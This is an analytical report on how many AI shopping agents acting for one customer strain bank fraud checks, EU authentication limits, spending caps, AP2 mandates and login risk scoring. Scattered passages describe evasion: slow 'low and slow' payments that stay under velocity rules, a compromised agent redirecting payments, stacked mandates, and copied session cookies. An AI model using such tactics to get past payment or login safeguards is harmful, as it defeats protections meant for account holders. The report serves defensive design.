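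*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tests a fraud detector on real payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. For each customer, the detector calculates the shortest and median gaps between recent payments, the number of payments in the last 10 and 30 minutes, and the number of different values in several important fields. It also summarizes past amounts. These features describe activity on the account but don't show whether a person or an agent made the payments.

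### The EU's counter for small payments

When a customer pays online, EU law normally requires the bank to apply *strong customer authentication*, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip this check for online payments of up to €30, but only while the customer's earlier payments since the last full check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

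Unlike an ordinary velocity check, this counter has no time window, so agents gain nothing by slowing down. Suppose twenty agents each make one €10 purchase with the same card. If the bank counts payments, the customer has to authenticate by the seventh purchase, and if it counts euros, by the twelfth. With a hundred such purchases a day, a bank that counts payments would interrupt the customer about fifteen times. (Customers can avoid some of this by putting a shop on a list of trusted payees, for which the bank may skip the check.)

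As with rate limits, a lot depends on what the limit is counted against. One bank asked the European Banking Authority, the EU regulator, whether relatives authorized to use a family account each get their own allowance. The regulator answered in *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* that they don't, because the limits apply to the account holder. Presumably an agent doesn't get its own allowance either. But the regulator also wrote that banks must count separately for each payment instrument. Twenty agents using one card would therefore share one allowance, but with a card each they could spend about €2,000 in total in small payments before the bank had to check with anyone. The answer doesn't cover virtual card numbers, which a customer can create in seconds.

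The regulation also requires banks to compare payments with what is typical of the customer. A bank may skip authentication for larger payments that it considers low-risk, but not if it finds abnormal spending or behavior, or something unusual about the device or software. A customer's first purchases through an agent could easily show both. The bank doesn't have to refuse these payments and only has to ask the customer to confirm them, but an agent that shops at 3 am may have to wait until the customer wakes up.

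These rules still apply. The Council of the EU adopted its position on a replacement on October 29, 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote around December 14 and that most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Why honest agents look like thieves

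Velocity checks look mainly for *card testing*, in which a thief makes small payments to find out which stolen cards work, and *account takeover*, in which an intruder empties a customer's account. Sajja notes that both tend to produce rapid bursts of payments followed by silence.

Agents that work in parallel can produce the same burst. Suppose a customer needs eight things for a new apartment, each costing $140 at a different shop. Buying them by hand takes two evenings, with a purchase about every half hour. Eight agents buy them all in ten minutes. The table applies four of Sajja's rules to the customer's card.

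| What the rule counts | Flags the card above | By hand | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in an hour | 3 | 2 or 3 | 8 |
| Different shops in 24 hours | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Total spent in 24 hours | $1,000 | $560 | $1,120 |
| Network addresses in 24 hours | 3 | 1 | up to 8 |

The agents can break all four rules while making the same purchases that the person makes without breaking any. Breaking one rule may be enough to trigger a review, so false alarms increase as a bank adds rules. Srivastava and Paul (2026) report in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that seven fraud detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest activity, together flagged 47% of it.

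Purchases by shopping agents may look even more like card testing to a shop when an AI company runs many customers' agents on the same servers. A popular shop will then receive payments with hundreds of different cards from a handful of network addresses. A rule that counts cards per address would flag these payments even if each customer made only one purchase.

Models that compare customers with their own history could also have trouble with agents. Tan and colleagues took 5,650 payments by customers with at least three earlier payments and replaced each customer's history with that of a randomly chosen stranger. The payments stayed the same, but the share that the system blocked rose from 4.5% to about 61%. None of these customers was known to be using an agent, and a customer's agents will usually buy things at least somewhat like the customer's past purchases. Still, the experiment shows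 that whether a payment is blocked can depend heavily on how well it fits the account's history, and payments made on a customer's first day with eight agents may fit poorly.

Some banks also check how the customer handles the device. Sheryl Shinn, chief information officer at Hometown Financial Group, told Banker & Tradesman that fraud tools look at typing rhythm and mouse movements, and block a transaction if it seems to come from a bot. An agent that pays through an API produces no typing or mouse movement at all, a gap that FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* also describes. (FICO sells fraud detection to banks.)

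Agents that pay slowly can avoid most of these checks. Under the rules in the table, a card can make a payment every twenty minutes, or 72 a day, as long as the agents use no more than five shops and spend no more than $1,000. Few people make that many payments. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Evolving Threats Beneath The Surface* (2026) describes criminals using the same approach, including "low and slow" bots that avoid simple velocity rules and a fraud ring that took a month to test lists of stolen cards. If an account holder's agents pay at this pace and their purchases average more than about $14, they will reach the $1,000 daily limit before the limit on the number of payments.

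### What a few agents do to the false alarms

Because fraud is rare, even a good fraud rule flags mostly honest customers. If 1,000 of a million shopping sessions are fraudulent, a rule that catches 900 of them and flags 1% of the honest sessions will also flag 9,990 honest ones. Only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

Suppose agents carry out 20,000 of the honest sessions, or 2% of the total, and the rule flags 80% of those agent sessions. The 80% is an assumed rate for agents that work in fast bursts.

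| | People only | With 20,000 agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sessions flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Honest people flagged | 9,990 | 9,790 |
| Honest agents flagged | 0 | 16,000 |
| Total flags | 10,890 | 26,690 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 3% |

The rule still flags the same 900 fraudulent sessions, but the bank's staff have to find them among nearly two and a half times as many flags. If they have time to review only 10,890 flags, the original number, and choose them at random, they will find about 370 of the 900. The bank could hire more reviewers, or it could raise the threshold, which would let more thieves through. If it automatically declines every flagged payment, it stops all 900 fraudulent sessions, but 16,000 customers' agents fail to buy what they were told to buy.

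At these rates, agents cause half of all false alarms once they make up only about 1.2% of sessions. This also affects people who never use an agent, because a theft from them is more likely to be missed among the false alarms in the queue.

### Two tests with simulated payments

Two studies from 2026 used simulated traffic to test fraud checks on payments by agents. Neither fully shows how often a bank would stop an honest customer's agents.

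Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, based their simulation on the prices of 1,647 online services and on 1,068 real payments by agents. Only six agents made those payments, and one of them made about 82%. The agents paid through x402, a system in which software pays for an online service before receiving it and can't reverse the payment. Srivastava and Paul simulated honest sessions and twenty kinds of fraud or misbehavior, including sellers that overcharge and agents that obey planted instructions. They set their detectors using honest traffic alone, aiming to flag no more than 10% of it.

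The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions in the main run, and 7.2% and 7.6% in two repetitions. For eight of the twenty kinds of fraud, they did no better than chance, meaning that they flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than honest ones. (One of the eight was a control that Srivastava and Paul designed to be undetectable.)

The detectors flagged 11% of the sessions in which an agent made payments too fast, or about four out of 37. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as 30%. The detectors probably missed most of these sessions because honest agents also pay quickly. Limits based on each agent's usual spending worked much better. The detectors caught 90% of sessions in which an agent exceeded its limit and 89% of those in which payments crept upward. They caught 53% of attempts to split a large payment into smaller ones.

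The median real payment in the study was $0.007, so a human review costing $1 would cost 143 times as much as the payment. Srivastava and Paul conclude that people can review an agent once enough evidence against it has built up, but can't review each payment. This problem largely disappears for payments of 50 cents or more, so it shouldn't affect ordinary card purchases.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested a system that approves a card payment, sends it for review or rejects it. Ogunsusi works on fraud risk at American Express but used a public set of about 1.3 million synthetic card payments, adding 1,422 simulated agents to it. The system rejected or sent for review about 65% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones.

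At those rates, about 27% of the escalated payments were fraudulent. That is far better than the 8% in the example above, but mainly because fraud was almost six times as common in Ogunsusi's data. With one fraud per thousand payments, only about 6% of the payments the same system escalated would be fraudulent.

The 1% is also weak evidence about how honest agents would fare. Ogunsusi attached agents to payments already in the data, so the honest agents kept the timing of simulated human shoppers, and gave each agent features such as a trust score and a spending limit. Ogunsusi counted large departures from an agent's expected pattern as attacks, and the system sent about 98% of them for review. A customer who switches from one agent to eight might well cause such a departure. The system did worse when an attacker took over a legitimate agent, approving 27% of those payments.

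### How many agents do banks see?

Agents were still a tiny part of payment traffic in 2025. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud detection, found that agents' activity across its network grew by 450% between the first and fourth quarters. Almost all of it was card payments at online shops. But there were fewer than 1,000 such events in January. If the first quarter averaged 1,000 a month, the fourth averaged 5,500, while the network handled about 1.7 billion payments a month. That is roughly three per million, compared with the 20,000 per million assumed in the example above.

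LexisNexis Risk Solutions could count only the agents it recognized, and an agent that uses the customer's own browser may pass for the customer, so the true number was probably higher. It would have to be thousands of times higher to match the example across the whole network, but a single shop popular with agents could reach that level much sooner. Kate Walton of J.P. Morgan Payments told Banker & Tradesman that agents' shopping "won't be at scale tomorrow," though she expects it to develop faster than online shopping did.

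In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) likewise describe adoption as early and limited. But in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, they write that traditional fraud models rely on human behavior patterns and become ineffective when agents start the payments.

Fraud checks that depend on human timing and habits are most at risk. A check on the amount or on a list of stolen cards works equally well whoever starts the payment, and Davidovic and Tourpe present no test of fraud models, so "ineffective" seems too strong. They don't want banks to give up on pace controls, and they list payment companies' failure to slow agents down as one source of risk, since errors can spread at machine speed.

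### Can banks retrain their models?

Fraud models were trained on payments made by people, but banks can retrain them on payments made by agents. *Agentic Commerce Bench* gives some idea of the possible benefit, because all of its honest traffic came from simulated agents. If a bank could likewise reduce the share of honest agents it flags from 80% to 6.5%, the 16,000 false alarms in the example would fall to 1,300, and about 7.5% of flags would be correct. That is almost as good as before the agents arrived, provided the bank still catches the same thieves. Srivastava and Paul's result on velocity suggests that it might miss many of the thieves who use fast agents themselves.

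Telling the model about the agent also helps, but perhaps not very much. Ogunsusi used F1, a score that combines the share of fraud caught with the share of flags that are right. Adding customers' past behavior to basic payment data raised the score from 52% to 67%, and adding information about the agent raised it to 69%. Payment companies have started to pass such information along. *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026) describes payment tokens from Stripe, Krauss's employer, that let an agent pay without seeing the card number. The tokens also send the shop risk signals, including the likelihood of card testing. Signed payment mandates, which record what the customer allowed, and ways to recognize an agent by its behavior could add better evidence.

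Retraining requires examples, though, and few exist so far. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, 5,500 agent payments a month contain five or six frauds. The bank also learns about most fraud late, when a customer disputes a charge.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of such a delay by replaying nine weeks of Coinbase payments and withholding each payment's fraud label for two weeks. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 fraudulent payments. With the number of blocked payments held equal, a standard model retrained every month caught about 10 percentage points more of the attack than the same model without retraining. *SR-Fraud*, in which a language model compares each payment with the customer's recent ones, caught about 35 points more, although it had seen no labeled examples of the attack. So banks may not have to wait for retraining to catch a new kind of fraud.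 But *SR-Fraud* also blocked most payments when the history didn't fit, so it might be quick to block a customer's first agents too.

Blocking payments also makes it harder for the bank to learn which ones are honest. Customers usually complain when the bank approves a fraudulent payment, so it learns from that mistake, but nothing shows it that a payment it blocked would have been fine. A bank that blocks 80% of honest agents therefore learns mainly from the other 20%, which are probably the slowest and most humanlike. The bank can get around this by asking the customer to confirm suspicious payments, since each answer gives it a labeled example within minutes. This works less well for a customer with twenty agents, who may get so many requests that they start approving them out of habit.

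## Do spending caps hold when many agents spend from one account?

Agents that pay slowly can get past many velocity checks, but not past a working cap on the account's total spending. A $1,000 cap limits twenty agents to the same $1,000 total as one agent. *APEX* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, states a formal guarantee that if the system checks each payment against the budget before settling it, the accepted payments never add up to more than the budget, whatever requests arrive. This limit doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it does depend on the system counting all of the account's spending in time.

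### Caps per purchase, per day and in total

A cap per period resets each day or month, while a total cap does not. The table compares both with a cap per purchase, assuming every agent tries to make ten $10 purchases a day.

| Cap | One agent, one day | Twenty agents, one day | Twenty agents, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per purchase | $100 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| $500 per day | $100 | $500 | $15,000 |
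| $1,000 in total | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The per-purchase cap never blocks a purchase here, but it still protects the principal from a single large mistake, such as an agent ordering a $3,000 sofa instead of a $30 cushion. The daily cap holds however many agents there are, but it resets every morning, and agents are much more likely than a person to reach it every day.

Who sets the cap also matters. A card issuer bases a credit limit on how much it expects the customer to repay, and a platform may set its own ceiling, as GitLab does for free-tier customers. Neither limit is much help to a principal whose agents spend $2,000 on a task worth $200, because only the principal knows what the task is worth.

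Some platforms therefore let principals set their own caps. Schematic (2026), which offers tools for controlling usage, gives the example of a company with 1,000 credits a month, a company-wide cap of 150 a day and a cap of 25 a day for one heavy user. When that user reaches 25, everyone else can keep working. Even under the company-wide cap, a company that spent 150 credits every day would use up the month's supply within a week.

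A spending cap can also be too blunt if an agent has gone wrong. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment but allows at most one change of recipient. A spending cap on the alternatives must be at least 12 to allow a change to the largest payment, but that also leaves room for all three smaller ones. If the payer decides to change only the largest payment, a compromised agent could send that payment to its old recipient and the other three to their alternatives, so that all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. Limiting the agent to one alternative payment reduces the worst case to 16 units.

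Limiting the number of payments as well as the money spent reduces worst-case losses by an amount that varies a lot. In batches of 16 to 64 simulated payments, the count limit cut these losses by 16% to 17% when a quarter of the payments could change. On the payment sequences from an existing set of test scenarios, with one change allowed, it cut them by only 2.7%.

### Two payments at the same moment

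A system can check every payment before settling it and still allow overspending. Suppose a company has $5,000 left in its monthly budget when two agents each try to pay $4,000. If the system looks up the balance for both payments before recording either, it finds $5,000 each time and approves both, and the company spends $8,000.

If N agents pay at the same time, they can spend up to N times the size of each payment, as long as one payment alone would fit under the cap. Twenty agents making $4,000 payments could spend $80,000 when only $5,000 remains. The gap between checking the cap and recording a payment may last only a fraction of a second, so a person who clicks "pay" every few minutes will almost never make two payments within it. Agents are more likely to do so because the same event, such as a price drop or a rate limit reset, can trigger them all at once.

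The remedy is to make the check and the deduction a single operation that no other request can interrupt. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, include this step in a payment system designed by their company, ChainIT. In outline, it works like this:

1. The system reserves the money. It subtracts the amount from the available balance only if enough is left, and refuses the payment otherwise.
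2. It sends the payment.
3. If the payment succeeds, the system records the reserved amount as spent. If the payment fails or someone cancels it, the system releases the money for other payments.

In the example, the first $4,000 reservation leaves $1,000, so the system refuses the second. The agent that reserves first gets to pay, and the number of agents no longer affects how much they can spend in total.

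Step 3 is difficult because the system sometimes can't confirm whether a payment succeeded. If the connection fails after the system sends $4,000, the bank may or may not have paid. Releasing the money could lead to overspending, and sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to determine whether the first payment went through before it tries again.

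Reservations also tie up money, as hotel holds on a guest's card do. If twenty agents each reserve $200 while they wait for a shop to confirm an order, no one else can use that $4,000, even though nobody has spent it. A cap with reservations can therefore block purchases that would have fitted within it.

Agents that can see a shared balance can still schedule more payments than it covers unless the money is reserved. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* describes a tool that subtracts past spending and scheduled payments from a limit, so an agent can see what is left before scheduling another payment. This helps a single agent plan, but twenty agents could all see the same $500 and each schedule a $500 payment. Dakota checks each payment again on its due date, so the cap should still hold, but nineteen payees might not get their money on time.

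### Paying twice with the same permission

A reservation stops two payments from using the same money, but the same purchase can still go through twice if the budget is large enough for both. This can happen by accident, for example if an agent gets no reply from a shop and submits the order again, or if two agents pick up the same task.

At eBay, Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested a way to prevent this (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026). Each permission to pay carries a unique number. When a payment first arrives with that number, the system marks it as used, again in one indivisible operation, and rejects any later payment with the same number. The system also checks that the permission matches the task, the agent and the shop, so nobody can use it elsewhere.

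In simulations, the system stopped every repeated or redirected payment. A simpler system that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none, which was inevitable because a copy of a valid permission also has a valid signature. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the extra checks.

### Caps that take effect late

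Many companies that charge for AI use add up usage data from time to time and block the customer once the total passes the cap, rather than enforcing the cap on each request. In April, GitLab (2026) introduced monthly caps on AI credits for whole subscriptions and for individual users. It told customers that a finance department could rely on spending never exceeding the approved amount. In the same announcement, it warned that use could go slightly over the cap because GitLab updates its usage data periodically, not in real time.

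How much extra depends on the number of agents:

overrun = N × spending rate × delay

If 50 agents each spend $0.50 a minute and the data arrive 30 minutes late, the overrun is 50 × $0.50 × 30 = $750. One agent would overrun by $15, which few companies would notice. (The formula assumes that the agents keep spending at the same rate and stop as soon as the block takes effect.)

GitLab doesn't publish how far its caps lag behind spending. Its GitLab Credits dashboard can be a few hours behind, but the caps may use fresher data. The assumed spending rate of $0.50 a minute is modest. GitLab charges $1 per on-demand credit, which buys 1.1 calls to Claude Opus 5, so that rate pays for about one call every two minutes. Agents that made four calls a minute would cost about $3.64 a minute each, and fifty of them would overrun the cap by about $5,450.

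An overrun matters most when the cap is small. A $750 overrun is only 3% of a $25,000 cap. But fifty agents that together spend $25 a minute reach a $500 cap in 20 minutes, before the first data arrive, and will have spent $1,250 by the time the block takes effect. GitLab has also developed daily caps for users, which it enforces after what it calls a short delay. With a daily cap, the overrun can recur every day until the monthly cap stops it.

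One likely reason platforms don't reserve money for each request is that nobody knows exactly what a request to an AI model will cost until the model has finished its answer. A platform could reserve the highest possible cost and release the unused part afterward, but this would tie up a lot of credit when many agents work at once. A principal can get a similar result by setting the cap lower. With an expected overrun of $750, a company that can't spend more than $5,000 should set its cap at $4,250, and lower it further before adding more agents.

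Even without delays, GitLab's user caps would miss some agent spending. Some of its automated agents run under a service account instead of the user's own. GitLab bills their work to the whole group, so it doesn't count toward the cap of the user who started them. Only the subscription cap limits this work, and once that cap is reached, GitLab suspends its credit-based AI features for everyone. One employee's agents could therefore stop colleagues from using those features while the employee's own count was still close to zero.

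GitLab gives the risk of unexpected bills as a reason for its caps, though it doesn't describe a customer who received one. Bills can grow quickly even when nothing malfunctions, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which set no limits on AI use. A cap only helps customers who set one, and the default in GitLab's *Flex dashboard*, where customers control spending on different features, is "Unlimited".

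### What the customer signs

A customer who lets agents shop may want to limit where they buy, what they buy and how much they spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the customer put these limits in a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what an agent may do. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards, is continuing the work.

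AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and the customer signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and price. If the customer will be away, they instead sign "open" mandates with conditions, such as a list of shops, a maximum price and an expiry date. The customer has to sign on a screen that an AI model doesn't control, so that an agent can't alter the conditions. The open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them without that key.

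When the agent finds something that meets the conditions, it signs closed mandates for that purchase and presents them with the customer's open ones. The shop checks the purchase mandate. The *credential provider*, which could be a bank or a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before releasing the card details. If a card network is involved, it checks the payment mandate too. The bank that issued the card may also receive the payment mandate, or at least a signal that an agent made the purchase.

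A signed mandate gives the bank better evidence than a velocity check. If eight agents buy eight things for an apartment in ten minutes, the bank can check whether the customer approved each payment's amount and shop. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the customer understood what they were signing. Dewald Nolte of Entersekt, which sells authentication to banks, told ITWeb that he expects fraudsters to talk customers into granting a powerful mandate to an agent.

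### What a mandate adds up

A payment mandate can set a maximum for each payment. It can also let the agent pay repeatedly, with a minimum interval, a maximum number of payments and a total budget, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. To apply the budget, the company that checks the mandate adds the new payment to everything already spent under the same mandate and compares the sum with the budget. (Developers have to be careful with the units. AP2 defines the maximum per payment in cents, but its example of a budget appears to be in dollars, so confusing the two could make a cap a hundred times too high.)

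The budget works only if somebody keeps a running total. FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates, records the budget as evidence but doesn't enforce it yet, because that would require storing a record of earlier payments. A company could check every signature correctly and still let an agent spend several times the budget.

The running total also has to be up to date when several agents pay at once. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the budget check as a comparison followed by an addition, and doesn't require the two steps to be one operation. Instead, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not use it for another purchase until it receives a receipt rejecting the first one. Payment companies may reject overlapping payments, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

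This puts the main duty on the agent's side, even though AP2 tells developers to treat every agent as a possible attacker. Zheng and colleagues note that AP2's guidance recommends keeping the agent's key in ordinary software that refuses to sign overlapping payments. This can reduce the risk as long as all the agents have to go through the same software.

### Several mandates from one person

Agents can't use one open mandate for overlapping purchases, so a customer who wants twenty agents to shop at the same time has a good reason to sign twenty mandates. If each mandate has a $1,000 budget, the customer has authorized $20,000 in total. AP2's budget rule adds up spending under each open mandate, but not across all the mandates a person has signed.

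*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that the agent chooses which open mandates cover a purchase. If two mandates allow office supplies, an agent that holds both could use up the first budget and then continue with the second, perhaps without the customer noticing. Renewing a mandate can cause the same problem. If a customer replaces a half-used $1,000 mandate with a new one and the count restarts at zero, the agent can spend $1,500 in all. Zheng and colleagues argue that signing a permission again must not refill its allowance, and that every payment route open to an agent must draw on the same record.

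AP2 lets developers add new kinds of conditions, so someone could write one that covers all of a customer's mandates. It would need a shared total, which a credential provider could keep for the cards it manages and a bank could keep for its own accounts. If the twenty mandates use cards from three banks, no bank sees all the spending, and the customer's own software may be the only place to add it up. Each card's credit limit still applies, but the three limits together are usually far more than the customer meant to spend.

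The card networks' plans for agents' purchases were still taking shape this year. Grant's *Demystifying the Agentic Commerce Enigma* (2026) describes the platforms that Visa and Mastercard each introduced for these purchases in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent's identity. This helps against impostors but doesn't by itself limit how much a genuine agent spends. In September, EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for agents' card payments, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). The draft covers cases where a customer's intent has to be managed over time, as it does when an agent makes many purchases under one instruction. EMVCo described the draft as a basis for discussion and possible specifications.

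On September 22, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the principles are meant to keep payments safe and to give customers and shops choice and control over how they pay and get paid. The banks acknowledge that customers fear agents will buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and warn that it is unclear who would be liable when something goes wrong.

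In a survey that PYMNTS cites, half of Americans had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. A bank could help protect customers who do let agents pay by adding up all their agents' spending and showing them one total. The bank already has the payment records for its own accounts, but it would need to know which payments came from agents, including those made with the customer's ordinary card details without a mandate.

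## What does login anomaly detection see when an agent signs in as the user?

Many websites check more than the password at login. *Risk-based authentication*, a form of anomaly detection, compares each login with the account's earlier ones. If the new login looks too unusual, the website asks for further proof of identity or refuses access.

The comparison uses whatever a browser reveals when someone signs in. The network address shows roughly where the person is and which company provides the connection, and the browser reports its version and operating system. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposed login system, also records the customer's usual login hours and mouse movements, and whether the customer types or pastes the password. An agent that signs in from a data center at 3 am could look unfamiliar in nearly every respect.

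The website turns these signals into a risk score. It lets the customer in without a noticeable check if the score is low, asks for more proof if it is higher, and blocks the login if it is very high. OpenAI, for example, may send a one-time code or ask the customer to approve the login in the ChatGPT app, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my login*.

### How the score works

Websites rarely disclose how they calculate the score. The first public evaluation of such a system came from Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, who tested theirs on logins to LinkedIn. Their score is a ratio of two likelihoods, that an attacker would produce a login like this one and that the real user would:

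g(x) = ∏ₖ [ p(A|xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ|u, L) ] × p(u|A) / p(u|L)

- u is the user's account, and x is the login, with features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the network address and the browser. The symbol ∏ₖ means that the terms for all the features are multiplied together.
- A stands for an attack and L for a legitimate login.
- p(A|xₖ) is the probability that a login with this feature is an attack. The website can estimate it from the reputation of the address or browser.
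- p(xₖ) is the share of all logins to the site that have this feature, and p(xₖ|u, L) is its share of this user's legitimate logins.
- p(u|A) is the probability that an attack, if there is one, targets this account, and p(u|L) is the account's share of all legitimate logins.

Suppose a customer in Berlin makes 90% of their logins through a home internet provider that accounts for 4% of all logins to the site. The middle part of the formula is then 0.04 / 0.9, or about 0.044. The customer's agent then signs in through a cloud company that accounts for 1% of the site's logins but has never appeared in this customer's history. A share of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the system reserves a small probability for anything new, say 0.1%. That gives 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, which is 225 times the figure for the home provider. If logins from the cloud company are also five times as likely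 to be attacks, the agent's login scores 1,125 times as high as the customer's usual one, not counting any difference in browser.

The formula assumes that attackers don't tailor their address and browser to the victim. Freeman and colleagues simulated attackers who do, with the threshold set so that the website would challenge 10% of legitimate logins. The system caught 99% of simulated attackers who used addresses from the victim's country, but only 74% of those who also copied the victim's browser details.

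The easiest attacker to catch was a simple script that had the right password and ran on a hosting company's servers. The system caught 99% of these logins while challenging only 1% of legitimate ones. An honest agent in a cloud browser also has the right password and a data center address, though its browser probably looks more ordinary than the script, which identified itself as a Python program.

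Later studies looked at how often these systems interrupt real users. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) examined eight popular services from the outside to find out which signals they used. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), by the same three researchers, followed 780 users of one website for 1.8 years and reports that even small configuration changes can greatly affect both security and convenience.

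*Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these studies, covered 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian telephone company Telenor. Once a system using the formula above had a history of 12 logins, it had to challenge the typical customer at every fourth login to block 99% of attackers who imitated the victim's location and browser. People who signed in less than once a month faced a challenge almost every time. If twenty agents each signed in once a day and were challenged at the one-in-four rate, their principal would get five challenges a day. Agents in an unfamiliar data center would probably cause more, at least at first.

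### Impossible travel

A simpler check uses only distance and time. If one account is active in two places and nobody could have traveled between them that fast, two people may be using it. Datadog's *Impossible travel scenario observed in Cloudflare logs* describes a rule in the company's monitoring software that flags a user who appears to have moved more than 500 km at more than 1,000 km/h since the previous log entry.

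Suppose a user signs in from Berlin at 9:00, and their agent's cloud browser signs in from Virginia at 9:02. The two places are about 6,700 km apart, so the implied speed is

6,700 km ÷ (2/60) h ≈ 200,000 km/h,

or about 200 times the threshold. To avoid a flag, the agent would have to wait about six hours and 40 minutes after the user's last activity. The user would then have to wait just as long after the agent finished.

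Because the rule compares each log entry with the one before, the number of flags depends on how often activity switches between the two places. If the user and the agent take turns, with eight logged actions each over a working day, there are 15 switches and up to 15 flags. Twenty agents in the same data center don't trigger the rule by themselves, but if they are constantly active, almost anything the user does causes two flags, one when activity moves to Berlin and one when it moves back.

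The rule can also miss real theft. It never flags an intruder who connects through a server in Berlin or in Hamburg, which is less than 500 km away.

### Four ways for an agent to get in

What a website can detect depends a lot on how the agent gets access.

| How the agent gets in | Is there a new login? | What the website receives |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser | No | The usual session, device and address |
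| A cloud browser given the password | Yes, the first time | A correct password from a new device in a data center |
| A copied session | No | A valid session cookie, often from a new machine or address |
| A separate delegated token | The user approves access once | Requests that carry an app's own token |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an agent that clicks, types and fills in forms in the user's Chrome browser, using existing logins. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app can also suggest using Chrome when the Chrome extension can use a session that is already open.

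These agents may never face a login check. The website checks the password and calculates the score when someone signs in, then gives the browser a session cookie. That cookie is enough until it expires or the website asks for a new login. An agent that starts work an hour later sends the same cookie from the same computer, so there is no new login to score. Only checks on activity after login could detect the agent.

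Since August 25, 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser has been able to sign in to websites, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the user enters the password, and a security code if necessary, in a form that sends them directly to the cloud browser without exposing them to the AI model.

The website therefore receives the right password and code from an unfamiliar computer, which can also happen in a phishing attack. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which monitors sign-ins to organizations' accounts, compares the locations of the device requesting approval and the device giving it to help distinguish real sign-ins from an attacker's. Those locations differ when a user in Berlin uses their phone to approve an agent's login from Virginia.

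If the website accepts the login, which might score as highly suspicious, the session stays open until it expires, and many later tasks can use it without another check.

An agent can also start with a session copied from the user's browser through its cookies. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a button that imports them into a separate browser on the same computer, so the network address usually stays the same. Browser Use's *Profile Use* (2025) offers to copy a local Chrome profile to agents in the cloud, which also changes the address. *agentcookie* (2026), an open-source program, syncs browser sessions from the user's Mac to a remote machine, with no separate login for each site.

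Thieves also copy cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that takes cookies from a browser and sends them to an attacker's server. In both cases, a valid session appears on another machine without a login. Microsoft checks for tokens used from unfamiliar places, but warns that this check's low- and medium-risk alerts are more likely than usual to be false.

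With OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, the user signs in normally and approves an app, and the service gives the app its own token. *How Manus handles login state and user credentials in the Cloud Browser*, from the identity software vendor Logto, calls this the gold standard because the token carries limited permissions that the user can revoke. However, it works only where the website supports OAuth. OpenAI also advises customers to use a connected app rather than the cloud browser when the app can do the task.

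The login check covers only the user's approval, which normally comes from a familiar device. After that, the service can expect requests from the app's servers and has no reason to compare their location with the user's. The token shows which app sent a request, but not how many agents share the token.

### How honest agents could hide a later intruder

If agents keep signing in from data centers for months, login checks may become less useful against thieves. Companies and researchers have documented most of the mechanisms, but mainly for VPNs (services that route a user's traffic through another location), travelers and attackers. It is mostly an inference that agents will have the same effects.

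Login anomaly detection is known to produce many false alarms. Palo Alto Networks' *Demystifying Impossible Traveler Detection* (2025) describes a basic rule that flags users who log in from more than one country within an hour, which can produce hundreds to thousands of alerts a day, depending on the size of the organization. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on securing software identities, warns that false alarms from VPNs and shared connections train security teams to ignore alerts. This is plausible, but NHIMG gives no measurements of how quickly it happens.

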